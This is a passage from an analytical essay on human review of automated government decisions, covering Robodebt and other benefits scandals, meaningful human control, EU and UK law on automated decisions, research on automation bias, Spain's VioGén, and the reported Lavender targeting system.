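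There is also good reason to think speed cameras work. In 2010, Cecilia Wilson and colleagues reviewed 35 studies from several countries for the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses evidence on health. The studies that measured crashes causing death or serious injury found reductions of between 11% and 44% near cameras. The reviewers thought better studies were needed to establish the size of the effect, but the results were all in the same direction.

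Appeals are a less useful measure of accuracy. Drivers may pay a mistaken fine because contesting it takes too much time, just as some Australians repaid debts they did not owe. Victoria's errors are informative because the state investigated them and corrected fines whether or not the driver had complained.

The cameras also have an easier task than the benefits systems. A camera directly measures what the law prohibits, as it happens, and takes a photograph that the driver can inspect. Robodebt estimated what someone had earned in a particular fortnight years earlier from a figure that did not contain this information, so better engineering could not have made the calculation reliable for casual workers.

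Automated penalties need checks even when the task is as simple as measuring a car's speed. In Baltimore, a newspaper found in 2012 that a camera had led to a speeding ticket for a car stopped at a red light. A police officer had approved the ticket, although the video showed the car was not moving. An audit that the city kept secret estimated that more than 10% of its camera tickets were wrong. The city shut the programme down in 2013.

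### Was responsibility missing?

None of the three benefits scandals is a clear example of Matthias's responsibility gap, in which a machine learns to do something nobody could have foreseen. Robodebt followed fixed rules. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called the system "extremely rigid" and said it would stay in place until people changed its rules. MiDAS also applied rules that people had written. The Dutch program did learn from data, but people had chosen its indicators, and the rule about full repayment came from how officials and judges understood the law.

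When Justice Murphy approved the first Australian settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful. He recalled the saying that, given a choice between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. The Royal Commission then obtained thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and concluded that there had been "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

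Relying on those documents, the claimants accused five senior officials of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew, or was recklessly indifferent to the possibility, that his conduct was unlawful and would probably cause harm. Justice Beach called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and said that the people who created it had shown contempt for individual rights. Because the case settled, no court had to decide whether the five were guilty of misfeasance. But no one had appeared culpable in 2021 partly because evidence was missing, and some of the people who could have supplied it had reasons not to.

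This supports Lauwaert and Oimann's distinction between harms for which nobody is responsible and harms whose culprits are hard to identify. It does not show that they are right about every system, since a future language-model agent might harm people in a way its users could not have predicted. But the Australian case gives us reason to doubt an agency that says this has happened, at least until an outsider has read its legal advice and internal messages.

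Penalties for the people responsible were much weaker than the findings against them. Taxpayers funded the compensation in all three cases. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could not sanction those who had already left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former officials. In these cases, institutions mostly failed to enforce responsibility that already existed. Legislators can address that failure without deciding whether a machine could be a moral agent.

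### Could people have stopped it?

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Robodebt did remove the staff checks on each file. Staff could find out when someone had worked, and a single phone call to an employer might have shown that a debt did not exist. But people remained in charge of Robodebt throughout. Ministers, lawyers and senior officials could have ended it in 2015, and had much stronger reasons to do so by early 2017.

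Robodebt weakens the idea that these systems failed because software has no feelings. The people who designed it knew what it was like to receive a frightening letter, and they sent the letters anyway. A sympathetic official might have helped a claimant who reached her, but the department had tried to keep most claimants from reaching anyone.

Independent reviewers were not enough either. The Australian tribunal examined individual cases and rejected the evidence, as defenders of appeals would want. Its rulings helped the people who had appealed, but they did not bind the department in other cases and the tribunal did not publish them, so the next claimant had to discover the same flaw for herself. The Royal Commission recommended publishing significant rulings of this kind, letting independent experts inspect the rules that automated systems follow, and giving a public body the power to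 audit those systems.

In the Netherlands, parents could appeal to judges, but for years the judges accepted the rule that was ruining the parents. Palmen identified unlawful conduct from inside the authority but had no power to make her superiors compensate anyone. In Michigan, staff took part in more than 22,000 fraud findings and still got nearly half of them wrong. All these people could understand a claimant's circumstances, but they sometimes lacked the evidence, the power to change the outcome, or the willingness to doubt what was in front of them. Automation bias may partly explain that unwillingness.

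## What it takes for a human to remain the decision-maker

An official can sign a penalty notice without having decided anything. In the benefits scandals, officials took part in many decisions that they were unable or unwilling to change. Policymakers still tend to prescribe a human reviewer as the remedy for automation. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) notes that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard for AI in government in the United States.

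### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase *meaningful human control*, and many states adopted it in the weapons negotiations without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based a definition on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. A man whose agoraphobia stops him from going outside to help someone fails the first requirement, because he sees the reason to help but cannot act on it. A victim of brainwashing fails the second.

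Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these requirements to people who act through machines:

1. *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
2. *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it does, and can also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

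Tracking depends on what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different. This idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A stopped clock does not track the time, even when it happens to be right. Similarly, a program that correctly cancels a payment does not track the claimant's circumstances if it would have cancelled the payment whatever they were.

The unlawful Australian cancellations fail this test. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the relevant reasons can belong to legislators or designers as well as to the system's operator. The program tracked Parliament's reasons reasonably well while cancellation was compulsory, but stopped tracking them once officials had discretion, because it could not consider a claimant's circumstances.

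The cancellations probably fail the tracing test too. To pass, somebody would have had to know that the program cancelled payments automatically, know that the law now required a judgment, and see that she was answerable for the mismatch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar failure with weapons. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so neither group has all of the necessary understanding.

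Robodebt shows that control is not enough to make a decision right. The scheme was arguably under meaningful human control, since it raised debts much as its designers intended and lawyers had warned that its method might be unlawful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under such control and still be used wrongly. They give the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and who is guilty because he controls it.

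Their definition also leaves open which reasons are relevant. A manager who cares mostly about savings and a claimant who cares about hardship could disagree about whether the same program tracks the right reasons. For a benefits agency, the statute will often settle which reasons are relevant.

The definition does not require someone to approve each action. Peter Asaro thinks a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, whereas the legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that commanders yet understand autonomous weapons well enough. They add that designers can improve control by simplifying a system's surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. A benefits agency could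 likewise use its automated system only for claimants whose employers report their pay every fortnight, and have staff handle casual workers with incomplete records.

### What a reviewer needs

Where an agency does rely on an official to check each case, she needs at least four things:

- time to consider the case;
- information that the program did not have or may have misread;
- competence in the law and in the program's typical mistakes;
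- authority to overrule the program without being penalised for it.

Time is the easiest requirement to calculate. Ten officials working 37.5 hours a week would have had about 68 seconds for each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly letters. Spending 20 minutes on each letter would have required about 178 officials.

More time would not have helped much without payslips or permission to phone the employer, because the annual income figure did not show when the person had worked.

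The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) explains why competence and authority matter. People who feel unqualified to question a complex system tend to defer to it. They may also fear the consequences of overruling it if it turns out to have been right. An official can blame the program if she wrongly confirms a penalty, but not if she wrongly drops one. Managers can reduce this imbalance by examining the penalties she confirmed as carefully as the ones she dropped.

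Some reviewers have no authority. In 2020, the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust students' grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public authorities mostly rely on the last exception, and Germany's section 35a is one such law. For decisions based on contract or consent,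 the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also make clear that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could add an official who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA to explain her credit score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and said that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had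 no protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA said it had not made a decision.

By the same reasoning, a fraud score could itself count as the decision in a benefits case if officials almost always followed it. But the ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, so courts may have to decide how far it applies to scores used within a single agency.

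A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive, covers police and prosecutors. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Its high-risk category includes AI that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding the output or stopping the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*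 (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, which applies to benefits systems, and 2 August 2028, which applies to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. They see a mismatch because the duty falls on the company that builds the system, while the bias appears in the office that uses it, where workload and management affect how carefully people check. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that an official relied too much on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

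Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records. Whoever makes such a decision must tell the person affected and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a reviewer who approves everything unread should not count. Anyone assessing the involvement must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling. But for most data, a decision without meaningful human involvement is still allowed if the safeguards apply, so a claimant may lose her payment before a person reviews her case.

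### Do people defer to machines?

These laws assume that a competent person with enough authority will notice a machine's mistakes, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a 2023 experiment described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to about 46%.

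Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for the same bias in decisions by public authorities and did not find it. In their first two experiments, 605 and 904 participants in the Netherlands evaluated teachers using a prediction of performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants followed the prediction no more often when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. This shows only that the algorithm had no special influence over them, not that they checked the prediction properly.

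In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found a different problem, which they call *selective adherence*. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

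*‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers in an experiment with a mock predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. The system's explanations had no effect on their trust. Such officers might reject bad recommendations, but also good ones that contradicted their prejudices.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A program gives most reports a score from 1 to 20. If it predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow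 the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

Staff could do this partly because they had heard or read the allegation themselves and could look up the family's records. But many of the errors were mild, and the staff did not know that the program was faulty, so the study does not show that they would catch every serious mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that automation bias is better documented in diagnosis, where there is a right answer to find. In predictions about what people will do, researchers more often find the opposite, *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a system after seeing it make mistakes. Time pressure and complex tasks make automation bias worse, and having to justify one's decisions to others reduces it.

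In a broader 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better. In most of these experiments nobody could appeal and nothing serious was at stake, so the average is a poor guide to how a combination would perform in any particular agency. The finding still gives agencies a reason to test a combination before relying on it.

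In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, others stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others demanded "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence mostly contradicts this. He also thinks the policies can do harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable and letting agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to front-line staff.

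### The 95% figure from Spain

The Spanish police use a program called VioGén to predict whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer records which of 35 risk indicators are present. The program adds up their weights and assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the police give her. A score that is too low can leave her exposed to a violent man, although it does not coerce her.

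Officers may raise the risk level that VioGén assigns but not lower it. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases and concludes that they treat it as more than a recommendation. The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also notes, so it predates the questionnaire that Eticas examined.

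That may be true, but the figure alone does not prove it. If the program underestimated the risk in one case in 20, officers who checked every case perfectly would leave 95% of the scores unchanged, but so could officers who checked nothing and occasionally raised a score on a hunch. The audit also cites an observation that officers relied more on the automatic score when the pandemic increased their workload. This is better evidence of deference, because there is no obvious reason the program would have become more accurate when officers were busier.

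The designers of VioGén chose the boundaries between risk levels partly to fit the resources available for protection. In 2021, about 87% of active cases were in the two lowest levels. Officers who thought a woman was in more danger than her score indicated could raise the score, but they would be asking for scarce protection that the system had been designed to ration.

The women could have supplied missing information, but they rarely knew that the algorithm had been used, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The government had also refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. Eticas notes that Spanish law requires audits only of fully automated systems, so VioGén was exempt because officers had the formal power to change its scores. In January 2025, the government announced a major overhaul after questions about the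 system's effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

### Twenty seconds a name

During the war in Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly gave only cursory review to targets marked by an automated system. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that the system was right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

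The army denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. The officers were anonymous, so readers cannot easily judge between the two accounts.

If the officers were right, the check itself was a worse problem than the shortage of time. Checking that a target was a man would reveal a mistake if the name belonged to a woman, but would almost never distinguish a militant from a male civilian. A reviewer could spend an hour on that check without catching most of the mistakes that mattered. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

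If the army was right, it should be able to say how many names its analysts rejected and why. European data protection law would not require it to disclose this, and even in Europe the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### When review adds errors

Even an honest and careful reviewer can make decisions worse, because she may overturn correct ones. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 penalties and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of these errors, which spares 20 innocent people. She also cancels some of the 950 correct penalties. Review reduces the total number of errors only if:

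950 × (share of correct penalties she overturns) < 20

The limit is 20 / 950, or about 2.1%. If she overturns 3% of the correct penalties, she adds about 28 or 29 errors in order to remove 20. More generally, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong and *c* is the share of those errors that she catches, the limit is:

(*e* × *c*) / (1 − *e*)

This treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is often implausible. Taking away an innocent person's income is usually worse than letting someone keep money she owes. The table shows how the limit changes if a wrongful penalty is five times as bad as a wrongly cancelled one and the reviewer still catches 40% of the program's errors.

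| Proposed penalties that are wrong | Limit if both errors are equally bad | Limit if a wrongful penalty is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 10.5% |
| 68% | 85% | None: she could overturn every correct penalty |

The last row uses the error rate of the fraud program in the earlier example. At that rate, almost any review would be better than penalising everyone the program flagged. With a very accurate program, the same reviewer could easily do more harm than good. Overturning a correct output can also be a worse mistake than leaving a wrong one in place. If it were twice as bad, the limit in the 5% case would fall to about 1.1%.

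The one-way rule in VioGén makes sense because leaving a woman in danger is worse than protecting her unnecessarily. A benefits agency could adopt the opposite rule and allow reviewers to cancel a proposed penalty but not to add one. If wrongful penalties are much worse than missed ones, this rule would do less harm than letting reviewers change the output in both directions.

Most agencies do not know either of the reviewer's rates. They can count how often she disagrees with the program, but they cannot tell which disagreements were right without investigating the cases. A count of disagreements, like the 95% figure from Spain, is therefore weak evidence of whether review is working.

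### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who cannot catch a machine's mistakes may still take the blame for them. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to a failure in a complex automated system can similarly protect the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, despite having had little control over what happened.

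One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Official accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the information in the control room was misleading.

In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The software had failed to classify her correctly. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

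The driver was partly to blame, since her job was to watch the road. But Uber had asked her to monitor an automated system for hours and react within seconds when it failed, which people do badly. It had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was in control. Elish's idea is most useful in such cases, where the operator's own mistake makes it easy to overlook everyone else's.

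The same could happen to a benefits official who confirms hundreds of penalties a day. Her signature identifies someone to blame, but it does not satisfy the tracing condition unless she can understand what the system does.

### Is there a right to a human?

If human review can add errors and misdirect blame, people may not need a right to it. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq examined several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the worry that machines do not treat people as individuals. He found that none justifies a general right. Human decisions can also be inaccurate, biased and hard to explain, and letting people appeal from a machine to a human may bring those faults back.

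Huq prefers a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision*. Courts could enforce standards for the whole system, such as accuracy and non-discrimination. This would have helped more people in Australia than individual appeals did, because one ruling against income averaging could have stopped it for everyone.

But an appeal differs from the review in the example above because the claimant can bring evidence that the program never had. People who appeal also tend to have grounds for complaint. Suppose that 40% of appealed penalties are wrong, rather than 5%. By the same formula, a reviewer who catches 40% of those errors can overturn up to about 27% of the correct penalties before she does more harm than good. If claimants bring payslips, she should also catch more than 40% of the errors.

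Huq's standards would give a claimant no way to show that a system that works well on average is wrong about her. They also depend on someone measuring the system's errors, and appeals are one way to discover those errors. The main weakness of appeals is that many people never make one, as Robodebt and MiDAS showed. Combining the two rights therefore seems better than choosing between them.

### Designing the reviewer's job

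Green proposes replacing trust in individual reviewers with *institutional oversight*. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm would first have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed. The agency would therefore bear the burden of proof before anyone lost money. This process would be slow, which is reasonable for a system that can cancel people's income but excessive for low-stakes uses such as sorting mail.

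Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) also look beyond the single reviewer in *Rethinking the Loop*, where they describe "encircling" AI in benefits programs with human oversight. Their report drew on a workshop that included claimants' advocates, officials and technical experts. Advocates are useful overseers because they see the people a program has harmed, including some who would never appeal on their own.

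Laux and Ruschemeier want the AI Act's technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and to hold both the companies that build systems and the organisations that use them accountable. Under such standards, a warning that automation bias exists would not be enough if research showed that such warnings make little difference.

Other proposals change what the reviewer sees. The EDPS recommends that systems display a confidence level for each output and refer unusual cases, such as a claim with conflicting income records, to a person. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested a more demanding approach in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than participants who received a suggestion with an explanation,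 but they liked the arrangement less. Agencies that want staff to process cases quickly would probably also prefer the explanations.

An agency can also test its reviewers with cases whose right answer it already knows. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to see whether the screeners notice. A benefits agency could insert old cases it had fully investigated, including some in which the program's accusation was false. It would learn how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct decisions they overturn. If they caught very few errors, the agency would have to give them more time or better information, or stop describing the decisions as theirs.
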